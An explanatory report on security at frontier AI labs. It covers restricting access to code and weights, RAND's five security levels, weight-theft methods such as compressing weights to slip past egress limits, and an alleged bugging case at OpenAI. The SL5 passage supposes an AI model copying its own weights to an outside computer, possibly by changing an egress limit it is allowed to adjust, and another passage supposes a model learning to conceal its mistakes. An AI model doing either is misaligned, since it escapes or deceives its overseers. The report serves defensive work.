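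Meta protects information partly by restricting physical access. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI also has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Restricting entry protects whiteboards, screens and conversations, which matters for ideas short enough to overhear, but it does not protect files that people elsewhere in the company can open.

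Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices spoke to Reuters in November 2026, and access to files was one of their main complaints. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), so anyone who could open the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Staff warned senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

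OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code, critical details of its models, or their weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The evidence that the monorepo exists isn't only from anonymous sources, since *15th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI engineer who described it openly.

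Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that three of Reuters' sources also said researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews. Skipping these reviews would make tampering with safety tests harder to notice. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. OpenAI said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in a security sprint, a short, concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Both accounts probably describe the same effort, in which case the move may have been temporary. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a recent sprint in which more than 250 people used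 the company's own models to find and repair flaws. Such repairs make it harder to take over an employee's account, but they don't reduce what that account can access.

Reuters' sources and OpenAI may both be right, because a company can tent its most important projects and still leave a lot of useful code open to its engineers. On RAND's scale, the open code resembles level 1, while a tent with a list of cleared staff resembles level 2 or 3. Radar Digital points out that the staff accounts don't show that broad access caused a leak. Such a leak could be hard to detect, though, because an engineer can read a file and remember the idea without taking anything.

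### How AI agents search what people could not

A monorepo makes it easier for engineers to work across many projects. OpenAI's was also dense and complicated, and AsiaOne notes that this may have deterred some attackers. An intruder would have had to guess a project's name, open files one at a time, and work out which version was current.

An AI coding agent can do this much faster. It can list the folders, search for likely terms, open the matching files, follow references between files, and summarise how a method works. Programmers routinely use agents this way. Anyone who takes over an agent, or the account it runs under, can do the same, so a company can no longer rely on disorganised files to hide information.

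Agents also increase the risk from honest employees' accounts. An engineer may have permission to read a million files but have opened only a few hundred. An agent working with that engineer's permissions can search all million.

GitHub lets a company limit an account to certain repositories, but a person who can read one folder in a repository can read them all, so organising the folders better doesn't restrict access. The company can require a code owner's approval before anyone changes a file, but this doesn't affect who can see it. If two projects should have different readers, they need separate repositories. Avakian also recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived keys and only the permissions it needs, so that it doesn't inherit all of an employee's access.

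Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access to a company's documents may also show people material they have no clearance to see. According to a court filing, an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such a tool therefore needs to check which documents the user is allowed to see and search only those.

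Such a check doesn't work if the secret was in the assistant's training data, because the model may repeat it to anyone. Starting at level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore restrict the use of secret insights as training data. At level 4, they also rule out coding assistants that run on another company's computers.

### How risk grows with the number of people

A short calculation shows why companies try to keep access lists short. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of keeping it. For *n* people, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

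1 − 0.999^*n*

With 50 people, this comes to about 5%, and with 1,000 people, about 63%. If the same 50 people keep the secret for five years, the chance of a leak rises to about 22%.

The 0.1% figure is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the real risk varies from person to person. A researcher a foreign government is trying to recruit is a greater risk than one nobody has noticed, and an outside attacker will look for the most careless person on the list. Secrecy rules can also increase the risk, because people who find them unworkable may start sharing files through private accounts.

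Leaks are also correlated. One phishing campaign can trick several people in a week, and a bitter dispute inside the company can give many employees a motive to leak at once. If each person's risk stays the same, this correlation means that fewer years will have any leaks, but those that do will have more of them on average.

The formula also ignores how much each leak reveals, so it misses much of the benefit of compartments. Suppose a company divides 1,000 employees into 20 groups of 50, each with its own secret. The chance of a leak somewhere in the company is still 63%, but the chance that any particular secret gets out is only 5%, and a single leaker can reveal only one of the twenty. Need-to-know therefore does more to limit how much gets out than to prevent leaks.

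### What the restrictions cost

The formula also leaves out what people do with the information they can see. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development. AI research often combines ideas about data, training and hardware, and researchers may not know which fact from another team would help them until they see it. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says relatively open research practices help OpenAI and Anthropic recruit people and encourage creative work.

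Teams that can't see each other's work will also repeat some of it. One team may spend a month and a lot of computing power on an approach that another has already tried without success. Failed experiments are especially likely to be repeated, because they don't lead to products that people outside the team would hear about.

It is hard to say how much these measures slow a company down, because the reports rely on staff impressions. The experts in RAND's study generally agreed that strong security is both necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company. If security is meant to protect a lead that gives the company time to work on safety, restrictions that slow research enough could eliminate that lead without any theft.

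For safety, the most serious problem with a restricted project is that the people who should assess it may not have access. Suppose a team changes its training method so that a model finishes long tasks more often, and the model also learns to conceal its mistakes. Safety staff without access to the project may see only the finished model. They won't know what changed or which behaviour to test for, and they may not hear of the project until its launch date is fixed.

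A summary like the one Dr. Chen received would be of little help to a safety reviewer. Dr. Chen wanted one fact, and the other team had no reason to hide it. A safety reviewer is looking for problems that the team may have missed or played down, and the team's own summary will probably omit or understate them too. The reviewer needs to see the training code, the records of the run and the original test results. RAND's level 5 makes review harder still, because if nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, no single reviewer can compare two projects or notice that their results would be dangerous together.

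Giving reviewers access adds little to the risk of a leak. On the earlier assumptions, adding five reviewers to a list of 50 people raises the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. Adding them to a list of five would double the chance, but only from 0.5% to 1%. The company can give reviewers read-only access and log what they open.

A company can therefore name a safety reviewer for every tented project at the start and give its head of safety a list of them all. If a project's owner wants to keep a reviewer out, someone who doesn't depend on the project's success should decide whether to allow it. The reviewer must also be free to report a problem to people outside the tent with the authority to stop the project.

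## Keeping model weights from being copied

Hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights, so a company can guard them more strictly than most of its other secrets. Most defences either let people use a model without being able to copy it or slow down an intruder who reaches the weights.

### Thirty-eight kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, and found real cases of most of them. The table gives one example from each of RAND's nine categories and a defence that helps against it.

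| Category | Kinds | Example | A defence that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated | Fast updates |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | Physical security keys |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software | Several independent layers of defence |
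| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights | Few copies, all of them tracked |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Limits on how much one account can ask |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up stray signals from equipment | Shielding |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in | Guards and regular searches |
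| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys | Vetting of suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | Two-party authorisation |

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a company with excellent login security can still lose its model weights to a bribed technician.

RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods probably infeasible for criminal gangs and lone insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals might never consider them. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about digital attacks and what weaker attackers can do, but they disagreed much more about spying, physical access and what states can do. Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that most of the state operations they know of never became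 public.

### Fewer copies and less access

RAND recommends keeping model weights in a small number of central, monitored storage systems, because a thief needs to reach only one copy. If an engineer copies a model to a test server and forgets about it after the test, a thief can steal the weights by breaking into that server, however well the company guards its main storage. The number of copies can't fall very far, though, because every data centre that answers customers' requests also needs the weights.

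Encryption scrambles model weights so that only someone with the right key can read them. It protects weights stored on a stolen drive or moving between data centres. It does much less against an intruder who gets the key or breaks into a machine that has already unscrambled the weights to run the model.

A narrow interface is a program that stands between people and the weights and offers only a few operations, such as sending the model a question or starting a training run. It has no command for reading out the weights. RAND wants the code behind it to be short and simple, since every extra function could contain a flaw. An interface like this stops a bribed researcher, or someone who has stolen a researcher's password, from downloading the model, but it doesn't stop an intruder who takes control of the machine it runs on.

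RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have direct access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces make this dispute less important, because researchers who can do all their work through an interface don't need direct access. In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give its researchers such interfaces. It also planned to place fake model weights on its systems as decoys that trigger an alarm when opened. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so the alarm is unlikely to be false.

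Some people still need access to the weights file itself, and two-party authorisation prevents any one of them from getting it alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission then expires automatically. This stops a thief with one stolen account or a corrupt engineer acting alone. It could still fail if two people work together, or if an approver habitually accepts requests without checking them.

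### Protecting weights while the model runs

While a model is answering questions, it needs its weights in readable form many times a second, often on machines that belong to someone else. Confidential computing uses hardware designed to protect data while it is in use. The processor sets up an isolated area of memory that other programs can't read, including those of the cloud provider that owns the machine.

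RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though it wasn't yet ready for everyday use. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among the field's priorities. They ranked a related idea, a tamper-resistant hardware module built specially to hold weights, eighth.

Confidential computing on today's AI chips keeps weights encrypted for only part of the time they are in use, though people often describe it as encrypting them throughout. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's recent chips encrypt data as it travels between processors, but hold the weights unencrypted in the chip's own memory, where rules about who may read that memory protect them. Encrypting the memory as well would slow every calculation too much. An attacker who can attach a probe to the chip may therefore be able to read the weights. Confidential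 computing also makes models take roughly 10 to 20% longer to respond, and Jain and colleagues say most models run without it.

Their own proposal is software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so that someone who captures the raw contents gets jumbled data. They present it as a way to make theft harder. It wouldn't help against an intruder who controls the server's operating system and can see where each piece is stored.

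### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It is one of the few defences that still work after an intruder has reached the weights. How well it works depends on the size of the weights file.

If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte, the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection. If the company lets only 1 gigabyte leave per day, copying the file takes 1,000 days. By then the model would be badly out of date, and the company would have had nearly three years to notice the theft.

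A thief can compress a model's weights before copying them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but limit the compression because the model has to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, then repair the damage later with some additional training.

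They tried this on a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters, cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. After this training, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model that started from random numbers and received the same training scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have come from the compressed file.

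Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, measured against 16 bits per parameter. The trillion-parameter example starts from 8 bits, so the saving is smaller:

8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 7

The file shrinks from 1,000 gigabytes to about 144, so stealing it takes about 144 days instead of 1,000. The table applies their other results to the same example.

| Bits per parameter | Size of file | Days at 1 GB a day | What happened in the experiments |
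|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | (Starting point of the example) |
| 3.01 | 376 GB | 376 | A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 65.5% on MMLU |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 144 | The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.5% to 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 73 | The same model fell to 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | A 70-billion-parameter model's numbers stayed close to the originals, but nobody tested what it could do |

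It isn't clear which row best describes a frontier model. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell to 48.5%, which suggests that larger models might be harder to compress, but that model also got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the parameter values were better preserved in the larger models they tried. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a compressed copy could still carry out a long hacking operation.

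A cautious company would base its limit on the smallest copy that might still be useful to a thief. For copying to take 1,000 days again, it would have to cut the limit from 1 gigabyte a day to 144 megabytes if the copy used 1.15 bits per parameter, or to 12.5 megabytes if it used 0.1 bits. It would also have to lower the limit whenever compression improved, unless its models grew at the same rate.

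Serving customers makes it hard to cap outgoing data tightly. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. At that rate, one gigabyte a day is enough for about 33,000 users, and 144 megabytes for about 4,800. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes of text every day, three times the size of the whole model in the example. So a company can put a very tight cap on the systems where it stores weights or does research, but not on its whole service. For the service, it has to limit each server separately and check that outgoing data looks like normal answers.

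An intruder might then hide stolen data inside normal-looking answers. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what each receives. The model in their example has 1.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Stealing it through text alone would take about 6,000 days, or 188 if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than 4 with it. They suggest producing images, sound and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only small amounts of data.

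How much the extra time is worth depends on whether anyone is watching. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is:

(1 − *p*)^*T*

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 1,000 days will almost certainly fail, but one who needs 144 days succeeds about 24% of the time. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, their chances of success rise to 37% and 87%. The formula is crude, since a thief who sends more data each day should be easier to detect, but it shows that a limit gives fairly little protection to a company with poor monitoring.

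RAND's experts debated these limits heatedly in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The compression results strengthen the sceptics' case. Even so, stealing the compressed file would take 144 days under the limits, compared with less than 20 minutes over an unrestricted gigabit connection. The limits would not slow someone who could carry the weights out on a drive.

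Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. It takes a tenth of a second to add and can't prevent a theft, but if the model turns up, the company can work out which data centre it was stolen from. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, which is a mild test, since their own method of repairing a compressed model used a billion. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

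### RAND's five security levels

RAND combines these defences into its five security levels for weights, one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions for weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs, multi-step login, regular updates | – |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, physical security keys, outside security reviews | – |
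| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines, narrow interfaces, multi-party authorisation, decoys, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, egress limits built into hardware, confidential computing, no unauthorised devices nearby | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network except for serving customers, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

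The jump from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing theft by employees. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop insiders, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. From SL3 on, a company has to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, so a single failure shouldn't be enough to lose the weights. At SL4, the company no longer relies on ordinary software for the most critical protections. An intruder with enough control could change a software limit on outgoing data, but a limit built into the hardware would stay in place.

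An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so a remote attacker first has to get a person or a device inside. Customers use models over the internet, so RAND exempts the models that serve them from isolation. It suggests developing hardware that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers. Until that hardware exists, the copy that serves customers will be easier to reach than the isolated copy.

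Companies test these defenses by paying people to attack them, which is called red-teaming. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with a large budget, access to the company's designs and code, and permission to act as a corrupt employee. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better specifications for such tests second in cost-effectiveness among all their priorities. Testers who get in reveal a definite weakness, but if they fail, the company knows only that people with their time and tools couldn't do it. An intelligence agency may have years to try and a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

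### What the companies have committed to

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require this standard, though it hadn't determined that it was. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including the two-party system. It also let only approved programs run on staff computers, required extra review and digital signatures for changes to sensitive code, and set preliminary egress limits. It described these limits as experimental, and said that setting them had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, and how. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

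ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once, but not states that target Anthropic in particular. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also changed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which it defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to copy a model. Two-party authorisation still makes copying harder for them, but the standard doesn't guarantee that it would stop them.

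The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thinks stronger protections will probably be necessary for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that the whole industry protect these models at roughly RAND's SL4. It won't commit to doing so alone, because it fears that careful companies would then fall behind, leaving the least careful to set the pace of AI development.

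Anthropic's more immediate plans are in a public list of goals, which it last revised on 19 October 2026. It wants to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before that deadline.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that such a network would need. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, its archive of completed work, also describes a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. The prototype is mainly meant to catch anyone who has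 tampered with a model or swapped it for another. Brown and colleagues note that checks of this kind can also make it harder to hide stolen data in answers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also bases protections on what a model can do. Version 3.1, published in April, sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND addresses those attackers at SL3, so the new level seems to fall between SL2 and SL3. The September 2025 version applied Level 4 to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

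OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. In the second version, from 2025, OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". This version is one of twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models.

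### A standard for the highest level

None of these policies commits a company to SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out what SL5 would require. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June.

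The standard has 43 controls in 10 families and is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Many high-security organisations already use a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and the SL5 Task Force wrote the standard as a set of additions to that catalogue. The 43 controls are therefore far from complete, and a company would also need most of what existing standards for highly secure systems require. The task force plans to map those requirements in later versions.

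This first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, mainly buildings, hardware and trained staff. A company can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre or replace a hundred thousand chips that lack a security feature, so if it waits until a model clearly needs SL5, it will be too late to protect that model. The physical requirements draw on American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets.

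The task force lets each company decide which of its models are capable enough to need this protection. That makes the standard easier to adopt, but a company under commercial pressure could set the threshold so high that no model ever reaches it.

Some of the necessary technology is also missing. The SL5 Task Force notes that AI chip makers don't design against physical attacks. Current systems have no good way to stop someone from combining several permitted operations to get data out. The task force lists staff vetting and attacker detection among its unresolved questions.

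The standard also covers the possibility that an AI model might try to copy itself to an outside computer, which the SL5 Task Force classes as a form of insider threat. Several of the defences work the same way against a model as against a person. To copy itself out, a model would have to get about a terabyte of data past the same egress limit. But a model that helps run the company's systems might have permission to change that limit, which is another reason to build the limit into hardware.

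### What it costs and whether it can work

RAND expects SL4 to require sacrificing much more convenience and speed than the levels below it. A researcher might have to wait for a review before taking results off the protected network, or for approval before installing software. At SL5, if a system on the isolated network breaks down, engineers can't plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers are waiting. The experts disagreed more about measures like these than about any others at the top two levels. Anthropic's prototypes should eventually provide better evidence about these measures than expert opinion does.

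Restricting interfaces and outgoing data may hinder some safety research more than ordinary product work. Researchers who study what happens inside a model record the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which can take up far more space than the answer itself. A narrow interface may not provide these numbers, and an egress limit may keep them on the protected network. Researchers can still do this work if the company gives them tools and computers inside that network, but the company has to plan for this when it designs the interface.

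Even at this price, the protection might not hold against the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. RAND also gave examples of security failures at organisations with much more experience of secrecy than any AI company, including American intelligence agencies and the security company Kaspersky, whose employees' iPhones attackers infected with spyware. The experts disagreed widely on this question too. At the extremes, some believed that SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

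A company also can't protect its weights from every attack by itself. It can't resist a military takeover, which is one of the 38 kinds of attack RAND lists, and it can do little if its own government decides to take the weights. RAND thinks SL5 would probably need help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, makes the case for such help. It proposes an American government programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that SL5 is available if it becomes strategically important.

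Doubts about SL5 are a weaker argument against lower levels. If a company can stop a leading state's routine operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to get the model, and most other attackers can't get it at all.

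## Hiring, monitoring and daily conduct of staff

Two-party authorisation stops a corrupt engineer from copying a model only if the colleague who approves the request reads it first. Encrypting an employee's laptop doesn't stop the employee from describing a training recipe to a friend. Staff also choose security settings, grant exceptions and respond to alarms, and some have to know a company's secrets to do their jobs. A company therefore has to think about whom it hires, how they behave, and how closely to watch them. A criminal case against an OpenAI engineer raises most of these problems.

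### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

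Security cameras had shown Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, near the room on several earlier dates. He was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. On 5 October he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications.

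Alfozan allegedly used AI to prepare. Before the recorder was installed, prosecutors say, he asked an internal productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators say he used his wife's chatbot account to research the recorder, including how to make it start when someone spoke and how to encrypt its memory card. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes these requests. An employer can log what staff ask its own tools, but it normally can't see what they ask at home on a relative's account.

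Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to a filing quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). The recorder behind the television was installed only around 28 September, so if prosecutors are right, the earlier recordings came from another device or an earlier occasion that nobody noticed. Some of the recordings came with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Such transcripts let a spy search weeks of meetings in seconds instead of listening to them all. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files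 to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

Nobody has proved that he was working for Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture and told him in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, which prosecutors say the Saudi government booked. But the complaint doesn't allege spying. In November his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished.

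On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail, which Tse said looked like a blank check. On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse did not regard the case, as it then stood, as a "spy story". The next day, prosecutors asked the court to jail Alfozan again. The hearing on that request was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. No court has decided whether Alfozan is guilty.

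### Checking applicants

A company first has to verify an applicant's identity. Constantin reports that before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. North Korea has placed IT workers at Western companies this way, often to earn money for the state. A false applicant may use a real engineer's name and work history, and have someone more skilled do the interview.

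Remote hiring makes it easier to get a job under a false identity, because the company may never meet the person it employs. The company can compare an identity document with the applicant's face on a live call, though software can now alter a face on video. Meeting the applicant in person is more reliable, as is calling a former employer on a number the company found itself, since a number supplied by the applicant may belong to a friend. The company can also require new staff to collect their laptops at an office, which prevents an accomplice from receiving the machine and letting someone abroad use it.

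Employers then vet real applicants for trustworthiness, typically by checking past jobs, criminal records and outside business interests. These checks only cover the past. Alfozan's LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta, according to *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026), and work at another large technology company would reassure most recruiters. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets in January 2026, joined the company in 2019 and began taking files three years later. He probably hadn't planned the theft when he was hired, so vetting could hardly have discovered it.

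When an employee moves to a more sensitive project, a company can repeat some of its hiring questions, such as whether the employee owns or advises another company, has been offered money for information, or has serious debts that someone seeking secrets could exploit. The company should respond with help as well as restrictions, because people who expect to lose their jobs over a debt will hide it.

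The companies have hired people with government experience in this work. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its staff. It also has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

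Intelligence veterans know that someone recruiting an insider may spend months befriending them and ask for something harmless, such as a paid opinion on published research, before asking for anything secret. But AI companies can't demand as much of their staff as intelligence agencies can. Agency employees accept lie-detector tests and intrusive questions about their private lives, while an AI researcher who dislikes such questions can usually find another well-paid job. Hiring intelligence veterans shows that companies take the problem seriously, but there is no public evidence yet on how many thefts it has prevented.

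### Rules for ordinary days

Training has to teach employees specific ways to protect confidential information. A new researcher needs to know which projects are secret, where to store project files, how to recognise a fake login page and whom to call about a mistake. Examples from the employee's own work help more than general warnings. An engineer who would never give a password to a stranger might still paste an error message into a public forum without noticing that it contains the name of an unreleased model.

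**Devices and accounts.** Work files belong on company devices and in company accounts, where the company can see who opens them and cancel access. Ding put Google's files in a personal cloud account, so he could still reach them even if Google closed his work account. Phones need rules too, because download logs don't record photographs of a screen. For the most sensitive meetings, a company can ban phones from the room, lock out people without permission and search the room regularly. OpenAI's recorder was in a room that Alfozan was allegedly able to enter without permission, which suggests that the lock did not fully enforce the rule on who could enter.

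Small facts that staff reveal in public or online can add up. If one employee's profile names an unusual speciality, another complains about a deadline, and a third mentions a shortage of chips, a rival can combine these into a reasonable guess about the next model. Staff should discuss only what the company has published and decline to comment on all rumours. If they denied only the false ones, their silence on the rest would reveal which were true.

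A confidentiality policy should not ban all talk about work. Employees have legal rights to discuss pay and working conditions and to report certain dangers, and the policy should state these exceptions clearly.

**Approaches from outsiders.** AI researchers often get job offers, so companies can't reasonably treat each one as espionage. A recruiter's questions are a better warning sign than the offer. Questions about whether a candidate can manage a team are probably part of ordinary hiring, but a recruiter who asks for the settings of a particular training run may be trying to get confidential information. "Expert calls", in which investors pay specialists by the hour, can also move into questions about confidential details.

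Employees should be able to report an odd approach quickly and without becoming suspects. Anthropic also warns in its filing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. This could include threats against relatives abroad. A threatened employee needs legal advice and perhaps protection for the family, but won't ask the company for either if they expect to be suspended. Employees should normally refer requests from government officials to the company's lawyers, who can check that the official is genuine, but should still be free to contact regulators themselves where the law allows it.

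**Travel.** Border officials in many countries can search laptops, and a laptop left in a hotel room can be stolen or tampered with. A company can lend travellers a laptop that holds only what they need for the trip, then inspect or erase it afterwards. It may also need to suspend their access to the most sensitive systems while they are abroad. These rules work best when they depend on the destination and the material, not on who is travelling or why.

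**AI tools.** When an employee pastes text into an outside chatbot, the text goes to another company's computers. Staff need an approved tool for confidential work, and it has to be good enough that they don't go back to the outside one. The company should also watch for patterns in what people ask internal tools. For example, a question about which rooms seat twelve people and a question about an executive's calendar each look innocent alone, but they are more concerning if the same person asks both and attends none of the meetings. To notice this, the company needs to log who asks each question and have someone review the logs.

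Typing a password into a fake login page is a common mistake, and the damage depends largely on how soon the company changes the password. If an engineer reports the mistake within ten minutes, the thief may get nothing, but an engineer who expects to be sacked may keep quiet and leave the thief with weeks of access. A company can encourage prompt reporting by thanking people who admit mistakes and punishing only those who hide them or repeat them recklessly. Managers have to report their own embarrassing mistakes too, or their staff won't believe the policy.

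### When somebody leaves

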